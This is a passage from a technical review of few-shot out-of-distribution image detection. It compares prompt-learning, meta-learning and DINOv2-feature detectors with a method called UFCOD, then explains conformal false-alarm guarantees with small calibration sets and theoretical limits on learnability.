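Researchers in specialised fields have changed the model or added data. *RS-OOD* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model built for satellite and aerial images. *CLASP* (2026) describes its medical detector as "zero-shot", but its tissue experiments use 1,815 unlabelled familiar images for calibration, far more than the few-shot task allows.

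### Learning a prompt from labelled images

An operator with labelled images can replace the fixed words "this is a photo of a" with vectors learned from those images. An earlier method, CoOp, adjusts the vectors until each image matches its class name, while keeping CLIP frozen. But the learned prompt can pick up irrelevant details. If most photographs of dogs include grass, the text vector for "dog" may start to match grass, and then an out-of-distribution image of a lawn will look in-distribution.

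*LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the backgrounds of familiar images as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. CLIP computes a vector for each of 196 regions in an image. If the image's true class isn't among the 200 class names that best match a region, LoCoOp treats that region as background. Training then makes the region's probabilities more equal across all the names, so that it matches none of them. Training takes about 1.4 times as long as it does for CoOp and needs no outside examples of unfamiliar inputs.

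All results in the table use ImageNet as the familiar data and the same CLIP encoder. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. GL-MCM takes MCM's score and adds the best match between any class name and any single image region. The CoOp and LoCoOp results also use the GL-MCM score.

| Detector | Labelled images | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 0.908 | 42.8% |
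| GL-MCM | 0 | 0.908 | 35.5% |
| CoOp | 1,000 | 0.903 | 36.6% |
| LoCoOp | 1,000 | 0.921 | 33.5% |
| CoOp | 16,000 | 0.918 | 30.7% |
| LoCoOp | 16,000 | 0.935 | 28.7% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned encoder | About 1 million | 0.910 | 42.2% |

The methods in this comparison use the same encoder and test images. LoCoOp's treatment of backgrounds helps, since CoOp with one image per class does slightly worse than GL-MCM, which uses no training images. But "one-shot" means one image for each of a thousand classes, so LoCoOp used a thousand labelled images to gain just over one percentage point of AUROC. UFCOD's hundred unlabelled images wouldn't be enough to train LoCoOp on this task.

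The baseline is also uncertain. *FA* (2025) lists CLIPN at 0.932 on the same benchmark, without any labelled ImageNet images. That would beat LoCoOp with a thousand labelled images, but *COOkeD* left CLIPN out of its comparison because its researchers couldn't reproduce the published results.

LoCoOp's tests don't cover a change of domain, because the familiar data was always ImageNet or a hundred of its classes. They don't test near-OOD detection much either. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks lack unfamiliar images close to ImageNet's classes, and adds tests on small groups of similar classes. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls some of its tests "cross-domain", but they change only the unfamiliar data and keep ImageNet or part of it as the familiar data.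 UFCOD's claim is about changing the familiar domain, which is a harder problem.

### Practising on many small tasks

Few-shot open-set recognition trains a network on many small tasks so that it can handle a new one from a few examples. *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* (2020) introduced one such method, PEELER. A training task might contain five known classes with a few labelled examples each, plus images from other classes that serve as unknowns. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the training loss has two parts. One trains the network to classify images from the known classes correctly, and the other trains it to spread its probabilities evenly over those classes when an image is unknown. The classes change from task to task, so the network can't succeed by memorising them.

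The unknown images come from the original training data, so an operator doesn't need to find any in the new domain. *One-Class Meta-Learning* (2021) doesn't need separate unknown classes even during training.

*Unlocking Transfer Learning for Open-World Few-Shot Recognition* (2024) includes a cross-domain test with only 25 labelled images, five from each of five known classes. The test starts from a network trained on part of ImageNet. The known classes, the unknown classes, or both are bird species from a separate collection. When one group was birds and the other was general ImageNet objects, the paper's method reached an AUROC of 0.924 or 0.998, depending on which group was known.

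When both groups were birds, the AUROC fell to 0.730, or 0.672 with one example per class. With five examples, PEELER scored 0.660 and a later method, SnaTCher, scored 0.707. The three five-example results are directly comparable, and they show slow progress on near-OOD inputs in a new domain. The newest method also trains further on the new task, which UFCOD does not do.

### Nearest neighbours in general-purpose features

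The simplest alternative is nearest-neighbour detection on the features of a broadly trained network. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using several frozen networks and ImageNet as the familiar data. DINOv2 did best, with an average FPR95 of 29.3% on the same four sources of unfamiliar images in the LoCoOp table. This is almost equal to LoCoOp's result with 16,000 labelled images, although the two methods use different networks. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four sources.

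Zhao and colleagues also report an FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 on NINCO and ImageNet-O, two sets of unfamiliar images meant to be hard, compared with 77.2% for a CLIP-type model. It is surprising that DINOv2 does so much better on the hard sets than on the usual ones, so this figure needs an independent check. The experiment also doesn't show how well the method would work with a hundred reference images, which is too few to represent each of ImageNet's thousand classes.

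The best evidence on detection with very small reference sets comes from factory inspection, where a detector looks for defects in photographs of a single product. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. DINOv2 divides each reference image into small patches and computes a vector for each patch. The detector stores these vectors, then measures the cosine distance from every patch of a new image to the nearest stored patch. A scratch shows up as a group of patches with no close match.

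Working with patches also eases the shortage of examples. *SubspaceAD* (2026) can fit a subspace to just one normal image, which it resizes to 672 pixels across and rotates 30 times. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so each version has 48 × 48 = 2,304 patches, and the 30 versions have about 69,000. The patches are far from independent, but they show how the surface of a normal product varies.

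The choice of network strongly affects accuracy. *Search is All You Need for Few-shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested the same kind of search with different frozen networks on two collections of product photographs, MVTec and VisA. With DINOv2, the AUROCs were 0.971 and 0.934. With MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, they were 0.728 and 0.703. Using smaller images lowered DINOv2's score on VisA to 0.892, presumably because small defects became harder to see.

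These are in one sense near-OOD tests in new domains, because a scratched bottle is still a bottle. But photographs of one product under fixed lighting vary very little, so a few of them show nearly all the normal variation. The ten classes in CIFAR-10 vary far more, and one image of each class would miss most of that variation.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) allows a more direct comparison with UFCOD because it uses nine of the twelve dataset pairs that Li and colleagues use. It applies Mahalanobis distance to DINOv2 features without class labels. The average AUROC was 0.975, against about 0.93 for UFCOD on the same pairs.

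| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Mahalanobis on DINOv2 | UFCOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.952 | 0.547 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.829 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 1.000 | 0.965 |

DINOv2 separates the near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, almost perfectly, while UFCOD barely beats guessing. Image resolution can't explain this gap because both datasets have images of the same size, though it might contribute to the perfect score against CelebA. Bolluyt and Comaniciu's results are consistent with this. Their Mahalanobis detectors on CLIP-type features averaged between 0.91 and 0.93 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet as the unfamiliar data. UFCOD's advantage on house numbers is harder to explain, but it suggests that diffusion features capture some differences in texture or structure that DINOv2 features tend to miss.

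The dataset pairs are the same, but other differences make the comparison uneven. DINOv2 was trained on a much broader collection of images than UFCOD's face model, so CIFAR-10 is less of a new domain for it. The version used here also has 768 features, so unless the researchers regularised the covariance matrix, they needed at least 769 familiar images to invert it, compared with the 150 that UFCOD used for CIFAR-10.

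An operator with a hundred unlabelled images could still use DINOv2 by measuring nearest-neighbour distances or shrinking the covariance estimate. Either detector would also take less compute than UFCOD, because it needs one network pass per image instead of ten. Li and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include such a detector, so it remains open whether UFCOD would beat it with the same hundred images.

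## How firmly can a false-alarm rate be guaranteed from a small sample?

An operator with no unfamiliar examples has to set the alarm threshold by its false-alarm rate. A hundred familiar examples are enough to guarantee that rate on average, but for any particular set of a hundred, the true rate can be twice the target.

### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to attach a false-alarm guarantee to almost any detector. The operator sets aside n familiar examples as a calibration set and builds the detector from other data. If a higher score s means a more unfamiliar input, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

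p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples scoring at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

If three of 100 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, its p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. For a target false-alarm rate α, the detector flags every input whose p-value is at most α.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If a new input is familiar and nothing sets it apart from the n calibration examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions when all the scores are sorted together. Its p-value is at most k/(n + 1) only if it lands in one of the top k positions, which has probability k/(n + 1). So the chance of a false alarm never exceeds α. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes false alarms rarer.

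The guarantee assumes only that nothing sets the new familiar input apart from the calibration examples. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration examples and the new input would leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a hundred calibration photographs of the same five patients are not exchangeable with new photographs of other patients.

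The formula uses only the order of the scores, so it works for Mahalanobis distance, UFCOD's soft minimum or the density of raw pixels. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that a detector is good. A detector that gave every input a random score would have the guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate but would catch only 5% of unfamiliar inputs. A detector that flagged images with low pixel density under a CIFAR-10 model would catch an even smaller share of house numbers.

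### The rate for one calibration set

With 100 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so a detector with a target below 0.99% would never raise an alarm. For a target of 5%, the detector flags inputs with p-values up to 5/101, which are those that score above the fifth-highest calibration score.

The fifth-highest score of one particular sample may be unusually high or low. Once the operator has fixed the threshold, the true false-alarm rate is a fixed but unknown number, which varies from one calibration set to another. If scores have no ties and the examples are independent, this rate follows a Beta distribution,

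rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) connects the result to tolerance regions, which statisticians had studied since the 1940s. The distribution is the same whatever the data look like, because converting every score to its percentile among all familiar inputs keeps the order and makes the scores uniform.

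For 100 examples and a 5% target, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution. Its mean is 4.95%, and 95% of it lies between about 1.6% and 9.9%. If a thousand clinics each calibrated a detector on their own 100 images, their average false-alarm rate would meet the target, but about 440 of them would have a rate above 5%, including about 24 with a rate above 10%.

Bates and colleagues point out that the relative spread of the rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(nα), where nα is the number of calibration examples above the threshold, here only about five. Lower targets therefore need more calibration examples. Even with 1,600, a detector with a 1% target could quite possibly have a true rate above 1.5%.

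A distance-based detector also needs a reference set. If the operator uses 50 of the 100 images for it, only 50 remain for calibration, and the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(2, 49) distribution, with a 95% range of about 0.5% to 10.6%. The average rate falls to 2/51, or 3.9%, because 5% of 51 is 2.55, which rounds down to 2. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives a general formula for this rounding loss, which is always less than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images.

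### Buying a guarantee for the examples in hand

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee applies only before calibration, or to the average over all possible calibrations. A single clinic has one calibration set, so its false-alarm rate may be higher than the guaranteed average. To limit the rate for the threshold it actually uses, the clinic can require a rate below 5% with, say, 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set.

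A higher threshold makes it more likely that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%. If the threshold is the score of the kth most unfamiliar calibration example, the true rate exceeds 5% only if fewer than k calibration examples fall among the most unfamiliar 5% of all familiar inputs. The number that fall there is binomial, so the chance of exceeding 5% is easy to compute for each k.

| Calibration examples | Alarm above | Average rate | 95% range | Chance that the rate exceeds 5% |
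|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fifth-highest score | 4.95% | 1.6% to 9.9% | 44% |
| 100 | Second-highest score | 1.98% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 3.7% |
| 50 | Second-highest score | 3.9% | 0.5% to 10.6% | 28% |
| 50 | Highest score | 1.96% | 0.05% to 7.1% | 7.7% |

With 100 examples, moving the threshold from the fifth-highest to the second-highest score gives the operator the 95% confidence they wanted. With 50, even a threshold at the highest score isn't enough. The minimum is 59 examples, because the chance that none of n examples falls in the top 5% is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) automates the choice of threshold for classifiers that return sets of labels. Its Small-Sample Beta Correction takes a target and a confidence level and returns the least strict threshold that satisfies both.

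The stricter threshold misses more unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.937, the detector catches about 70% of them at a false-alarm rate of 4.95% and about 54% at 1.98%.

The calculation assumes that the operator chose the target in advance. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, they are valid at every threshold, which lets an operator look at the scores before deciding where to set the alarm. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. The increase is larger with 100 examples. Their exact formula raises the two smallest possible p-values, 1/101 and 2/101, to 0.045 and 0.058, so at a 5% target the detector can flag only inputs that score above every calibration example.

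An operator could also check the threshold on more familiar images. Zwart recommends a separate audit set for this, because the calibration examples were used to choose the threshold and so can't test it independently. But even 59 fresh images with no alarms would only just establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%.

### Why z-scores are no substitute

UFCOD applies a single threshold to z-scores in every domain. If these scores followed a standard normal distribution, a threshold of 1.645 would give a 5% false-alarm rate. But detector scores often have a longer upper tail. If the raw scores of familiar inputs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the rate at that threshold is 7.1%. At a threshold of 3, the rate is 1.8%, nearly 14 times the 0.13% expected under a normal distribution. If the operator knows only the mean and standard deviation,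 the rate at the 1.645 threshold could be as high as 27%.

Li and colleagues report that z-scores for familiar inputs averaged 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and −0.12 on SVHN, with standard deviations of 0.86 and 1.06. These are reasonably close to 0 and 1, so the conversion puts the two domains on a similar scale. But false alarms come from the upper tail, and Li and colleagues give no false-alarm rates at any threshold.

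Replacing the z-score with a conformal p-value would require no new model and almost no extra computation, but it would require calibration examples that the detector treats exactly as it treats new inputs. UFCOD's procedure doesn't supply such examples.

### Using the same examples twice

Li and colleagues take the mean and standard deviation for their z-scores from the reference set itself. A reference is at distance zero from itself, so it scores lower than an equally typical new image. With plain nearest-neighbour distance, every reference would score exactly 0. If an operator used those scores for calibration, any new image that wasn't an exact copy of a reference would get the smallest possible p-value, and the detector would flag it.

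Choosing references for coverage causes a subtler bias. Facility location picks references close to the rest of the pool, so the leftover images tend to be closer to the references than new familiar images are. Suppose an operator has three familiar images, each described by a number drawn uniformly from the same interval, and uses one as the reference and the other two for calibration. If the operator picks the reference at random, a new familiar image is farther from it than both calibration images one time in three, matching the rank argument. Picking the middle image because it covers the others best raises this rate to three in eight. The operator can avoid the bias by first splitting the images at random and then choosing references from only one part.

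Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for both fitting and calibration, so several methods use the same examples for both. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) defines versions that fit the detector repeatedly, each time scoring the examples left out of that fit. With 100 images, the leave-one-out version scores each image against the other 99. A new image is usually scored against all 100, so it has one more chance of a close match. The difference is slight, but it means the rank argument no longer applies exactly.

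Full conformal prediction removes the difference by treating every image alike. The operator adds each new image separately to the 100 familiar ones and scores each of the 101 against the other 100. If the new image is also familiar, its score is again equally likely to take any rank. Hennhöfer and Preisach present their methods as a compromise because full conformal prediction normally means refitting the detector for every input. For distances between UFCOD's pairs of numbers, the extra computation would be trivial, and the operator could use all 100 images both as references and for calibration.

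That guarantee still holds only on average. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reported that finite-sample guarantees for one set of examples existed only when the calibration data were separate. According to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), researchers have since obtained one for full conformal prediction, assuming the fitted method is stable. The Beta calculation therefore applies directly only when the operator splits the data.

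Smoothing is another way to get finer p-values from a small sample. The software package nonconform, described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), has a smoothing option that produces p-values below 1/(n + 1). The paper warns that this option is strictly speaking not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee. The extra precision comes from assumptions about the tail of the score distribution, which a small sample can't test.

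### Four photographs of a product

Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, tested leave-one-out calibration with four or eight normal images of each product, using frozen DINOv2 features to inspect photographs from MVTec and VisA. With four images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, so false-alarm targets of 1%, 5% and 10% produced no alarms.

With four reference images and a target of 20%, the false-alarm rate on clean MVTec photographs was 21.2%. The next test kept the reference images clean but altered the test images slightly, as a different camera or file format might.

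| Change to the test images | MVTec | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 21.9% | 14.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| Random noise | 34.1% | 13.3% |
| JPEG compression | 33.6% | 14.5% |

Noise and compression raised the scores of normal MVTec images but hardly changed those of VisA images, for reasons that Thai and Nguyen don't identify. False-alarm rates also varied widely between products. With noise, they ranged from 16.9% to 48.1% across the middle half of MVTec's 15 categories. Doubling the number of references to eight lowered the overall rate to 28.1%, but with smaller steps between p-values, the detector's effective target was then 11.1%.

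Part of the problem on MVTec existed before the images were corrupted. When Thai and Nguyen scored calibration and test images with the same leave-one-out detectors, the false-alarm rate on clean images rose from 21.2% to 25.7%. The extra reference previously given to new images had apparently masked some false alarms.

Thai and Nguyen also asked whether an operator could borrow a threshold from other products, for which normal images are plentiful. The sample size is then the number of products. Suppose one product in 20 triggers constant false alarms and the rest trigger none, so the average rate is 5%. The chance that n randomly chosen products all trigger none is 0.95ⁿ, so the operator again needs at least 59 products for 95% confidence. Targets of 10% and 20% require at least 29 and 14 products. Extra photographs of the same products would not reduce these numbers. Thai and Nguyen had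 only three or four products left for the final check, and their procedure did not certify a threshold in any of the 960 configurations they tried.

These minimums apply to methods that make no assumptions about how false-alarm rates vary between products, and an uncertified threshold may still work tolerably. Setting the threshold on pooled normal images from other products, with a target of 5%, gave average false-alarm rates of 7.5% within MVTec and 6.0% within VisA. Li and colleagues tested UFCOD, which uses a single threshold, on three familiar datasets. That is far too few to certify the threshold's false-alarm rate in a new domain, even if none had produced a single false alarm.

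### Many inputs at once

A clinic that checks 10,000 images a month may care less about the false-alarm rate than about the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the standard way to control this rate at a level α. It sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most αr/m, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values.

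Conformal p-values that share a calibration set aren't independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input gets a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence, on average over calibration sets.

The dependence does invalidate Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of a whole batch to test whether it contains anything unfamiliar. With three new inputs for every calibration example and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the true rate approaches 20.5% as the samples grow. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, it is at least 71.7%. Bates and colleagues provide a correction.

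Even the valid procedure is of little use with a small calibration set. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar and the target false discovery rate is 10%. With 100 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so the procedure must flag at least 991 images or none. A perfect detector would score all 100 unfamiliar images above every calibration example, but typically only about 98 familiar images would also score that high. The total of about 198 is too few, so the procedure would flag nothing. Even with a perfect detector, it would need roughly 900 calibration examples to flag any images.

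Even with a larger calibration set, a detector's error rate still depends on which examples happen to be drawn. Bates and colleagues calibrated detectors on seven standard datasets, using about 1,100 to 2,000 examples and aiming for a false discovery rate of 20%. The table shows three of the datasets. "Unlucky" means the 90th percentile over random splits of the data, and the adjusted p-values hold for a given calibration set with 90% confidence.

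| Dataset | Unlucky false discovery rate, ordinary | Unlucky false discovery rate, adjusted | Outliers caught, ordinary | Outliers caught, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The adjustment for the stronger guarantee removes almost no detections when the detector separates the groups well, but removes most of them when it separates the groups poorly.

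### Drift

Exchangeability fails when the familiar inputs change. If a clinic buys a new camera, the clinic's calibration scores still come from the old one, so they put no limit on the false-alarm rate for images from the new camera. If the clinic wants those images to count as familiar, it needs to recalibrate with them.

When only the mix of familiar inputs changes, the operator can weight the calibration examples instead of replacing them. Each example's weight is proportional to how common its kind of input is now relative to before. If the weights are right, the guarantee holds again, but the effective sample is smaller. Suppose only ten of the 100 calibration images resemble the new conditions. If those ten and the new input have equal weight and the others have almost none, the smallest possible p-value is about 1/11, or 9%, so a 5% target produces no alarms.

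*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) shows that the usual remedy, adding a random amount to break up the coarse steps, allows smaller p-values but makes the detector catch fewer anomalies. Whether it flags an input also then depends partly on chance. Both problems are worst with little data. An operator with a hundred images would probably do better to collect new ones under the new conditions.

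### Learning from human feedback

A detector in use can collect new examples if people check some of its decisions. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) has people label every flagged input and a small random share of the accepted ones, because labeling only the flagged inputs would not show how many familiar inputs the detector accepts or how many unfamiliar ones it misses.

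Suppose a detector flags 60 of 1,000 inputs, and people find that 45 of the 60 are familiar. They also check a random tenth of the 940 accepted inputs, and 93 of those 94 are familiar. Each accepted input they check represents ten, so the detector accepted about 930 familiar inputs and 10 unfamiliar ones. The estimated false-alarm rate is 45 out of 975, or 4.6%. The estimated miss rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%, but it depends on the single unfamiliar input found among the 94.

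In the 2024 paper's title, "false positives" are unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar, so the method controls the miss rate, not the false-alarm rate. It computes an upper confidence bound on the miss rate and updates the threshold to keep the bound below a target. *ASAT* (2025) extends this approach by also updating the detector score. Its bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so repeated updating doesn't invalidate them, but they assume that the human labels are correct and that the inputs don't drift. To handle drift, *ASAT* suggests watching for a change and then starting again.

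The same feedback can supply fresh familiar examples for conformal calibration if people choose which inputs to check without regard to their scores. If they added only inputs that the detector accepted, the new examples would lack the highest scores. An operator who aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate and replaced the whole calibration set with accepted inputs would see the true rate rise to about 9.8% after one round and 14.3% after two. Checking a random 1% of 10,000 monthly inputs avoids this and provides up to 100 new familiar examples a month, the number the operator had at the start.

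## Can any detector guarantee that it will catch unfamiliar inputs?

No detector can guarantee that it will catch unfamiliar inputs unless we assume something about what they will be like. Conformal p-values limit false alarms because the operator has a sample of familiar inputs, but they can't limit misses when the operator has no sample of unfamiliar ones. Existing guarantees either assume something about the unfamiliar inputs, such as a gap between them and the familiar ones, or cover only unfamiliar inputs that someone already has.

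### An OOD distribution for every detector to miss

A detector flags some inputs and accepts the rest. Unless it flags everything, some OOD distribution could lie entirely among the inputs it accepts, and the detector would miss all of it. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Removing the flagged 5% from the ID distribution leaves a slightly different distribution, and the detector never flags a sample from it.

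Nobody would want an alarm for that distribution, but detectors can also miss inputs that matter. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, and UFCOD reduces it to two numbers. Fixing those two numbers leaves roughly 3,070 dimensions free, so a huge range of images gets the same detector score as a typical familiar image, presumably including many that look nothing like the familiar ones.

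*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a related result for any detector score. If different familiar inputs can share a score, there is an OOD distribution for which the score does no better than guessing at any threshold. The proof constructs this distribution by changing which inputs produce the scores while keeping the distribution of scores the same.

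In one example, the familiar data follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, and the detector knows its density exactly. The unfamiliar data are the same samples, each moved onto a diagonal line at its original distance from the origin. The density depends only on that distance, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same distribution of scores and the AUROC is 0.5. A two-sided typicality test also fails, as does Mahalanobis distance, which here is the distance from the origin. A detector that flagged points on the diagonal would catch all of these inputs, but it would miss other kinds of unfamiliar inputs.

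The theorem implies that no detector is best against every OOD distribution, and that comparing detectors makes sense only for a stated family of OOD distributions. It doesn't imply that a detector will fail on the images a clinic actually receives, because the OOD distribution in the theorem depends on the detector.

### What "learnable" means

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when more familiar examples help. Its theory starts from a list of the situations that an operator considers possible. Each situation consists of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and the share of inputs that are OOD. The risk R of a detection rule is its expected error on the resulting mixture, counting misses, false alarms and any familiar inputs it puts in the wrong class.

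Detection is learnable if some algorithm A, given only n familiar examples S, gets close to the best rule h in a chosen set H:

E[R(A(S))] − min R(h) ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

The same ε(n) has to work for every situation on the list. The definition compares the algorithm only with the best rule in H, so a problem can be "learnable" even if every rule in H misses half the unfamiliar inputs.

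### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

Suppose familiar inputs are numbers distributed evenly between 0 and 2, and unfamiliar inputs are distributed evenly between 1 and 3. An input between 1 and 2 could be either. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts inputs in that range as familiar and is wrong 5% of the time. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best rule flags them and is wrong 5% of the time, while a detector that accepted them would be wrong 45% of the time. Familiar examples alone can't determine which case applies, however many there are.

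Fang and colleagues prove that such an overlap makes detection unlearnable if the share of unfamiliar inputs can take any value and H contains both a rule that makes no errors on the familiar data and a rule that makes none on the unfamiliar data. With a single familiar class, "never raise an alarm" and "always raise an alarm" are two such rules. If the list of situations is unrestricted, detection is unlearnable for any H that offers a real choice about what to flag.

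The distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are most likely to overlap for near-OOD inputs, such as a new disease that sometimes looks exactly like an old one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that the algorithm knows what share of inputs are unfamiliar, and note that detection can then be learnable despite overlap. But even the best rule makes errors where the two distributions overlap.

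Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and found similar impossibility results. AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so not knowing their share can't be the only obstacle.

### Why a lack of overlap isn't enough

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath assume that the distributions of animal photographs and house-number pictures don't overlap. This is reasonable, since the same image would probably never appear in both, but they acknowledge that nobody can test it.

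Detection can still be unlearnable. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of rules with limited flexibility, meaning a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the rules can divide in every possible way). Their proof also requires that every input has some rule that flags it, and that some rule accepts infinitely many inputs. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, and networks of a fixed size usually have one. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection remains unlearnable even when the algorithm can choose any rule. They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a set with limited flexibility would be enough if it always contained a perfect rule.

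Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect when they fall in the gaps between familiar examples. Suppose the familiar data are a million different images, all equally common, and the only unfamiliar input is one other image. After a hundred examples, almost every new familiar image is one the detector has never seen, just like the unfamiliar image. Although the unfamiliar image isn't one of the million, it needn't look any different from them.

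Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every situation where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, while a detector that never raises an alarm has an error of 10%.

Fang and colleagues prove that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, a detector based on an ordinary neural network with a suitable architecture can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 different colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. A sufficiently flexible detector could accept the images it had already seen and reject all others. It would never miss an unfamiliar image, but it would keep raising false alarms until it had seen nearly every image of the familiar kind.

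They also give a condition closer to practice. Suppose there are only finitely many possible ID distributions, and the inputs lie in a bounded region. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single rule comes close to the best possible performance on the familiar data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. A clinic would have to know, for instance, that one rule separates its lesion photographs from shoes, from unwanted camera types and from every disease missing from its data. It can't determine this from familiar photographs.

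### Assuming a gap

Detection becomes much easier if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a reference and flag the rest, and it will catch every unfamiliar input. This rule is nearest-neighbour detection with τ as the threshold, and Garov and Chaudhuri use it in their proofs.

The detector catches every unfamiliar input even with a single reference example, but this depends entirely on τ, which the operator can't determine from familiar inputs. Having few examples only increases false alarms, which the operator can measure with more familiar inputs.

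The number of references needed to keep false alarms low depends on the size and dimension of the familiar region. Suppose familiar inputs have two features and lie in a square 4 units across, and the gap is more than 1 unit. Dividing the square into 36 equal cells makes any two points in the same cell less than 1 unit apart. A familiar input can cause a false alarm only if its cell contains no reference. With 100 references, the average chance of this is at most 13%, however the familiar inputs are distributed. With ten features, the same argument requires dividing the region into 13^10 cells, or about 138 billion, and using roughly 400 billion references to keep the same limit. These are worst-case figures, and real features often vary in far fewer directions than their number suggests.

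Without a known limit on the size of the familiar region, the algorithm still works given enough examples, but no fixed number is enough for every ID distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri call this non-uniform learnability. An operator with a hundred images could not use this guarantee to determine whether they are enough.

### Other assumptions that could replace the gap

Garov and Chaudhuri show that smoothness can replace a fixed gap when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap. If the density of unfamiliar inputs is zero at every familiar example and can't rise faster than a known rate, few unfamiliar inputs can lie near those examples. With one feature and a density that rises by at most C per unit of distance, the interval within r of a familiar example contains at most Cr² of the unfamiliar probability. If C = 1 and r = 0.01, a detector that accepts everything within r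 of any of 100 familiar examples misses at most 1% of unfamiliar inputs.

This is one of the few theoretical results that could apply to near-OOD inputs, but the operator has to know C. The assumption also excludes a source that repeatedly sends the same unfamiliar image, because all its probability is on one image. If the familiar density is smooth instead of the unfamiliar one, their algorithm estimates the familiar density and accepts only regions where it is high enough. The theory therefore supports both distances and densities, under different assumptions.

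They also consider familiar data that fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The detector can then accept every point inside the convex hull of its examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. With a hundred examples and 768 features, the hull has at most 99 dimensions and therefore no volume, so the detector would flag nearly everything. Even with two features, the rule can fail if most familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle, because the hull of any finite sample touches that edge at only a finite number of points.

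### Can an operator check for a gap?

A sample of unfamiliar inputs can't prove the assumption that a gap of τ separates them from familiar inputs, though it can disprove it. One unfamiliar test image within τ of a familiar image is enough to show that the assumption is false. If the sample contains no such image, the next one drawn could still be that close, because the smallest distance between two samples is never less than the smallest distance between the distributions they come from.

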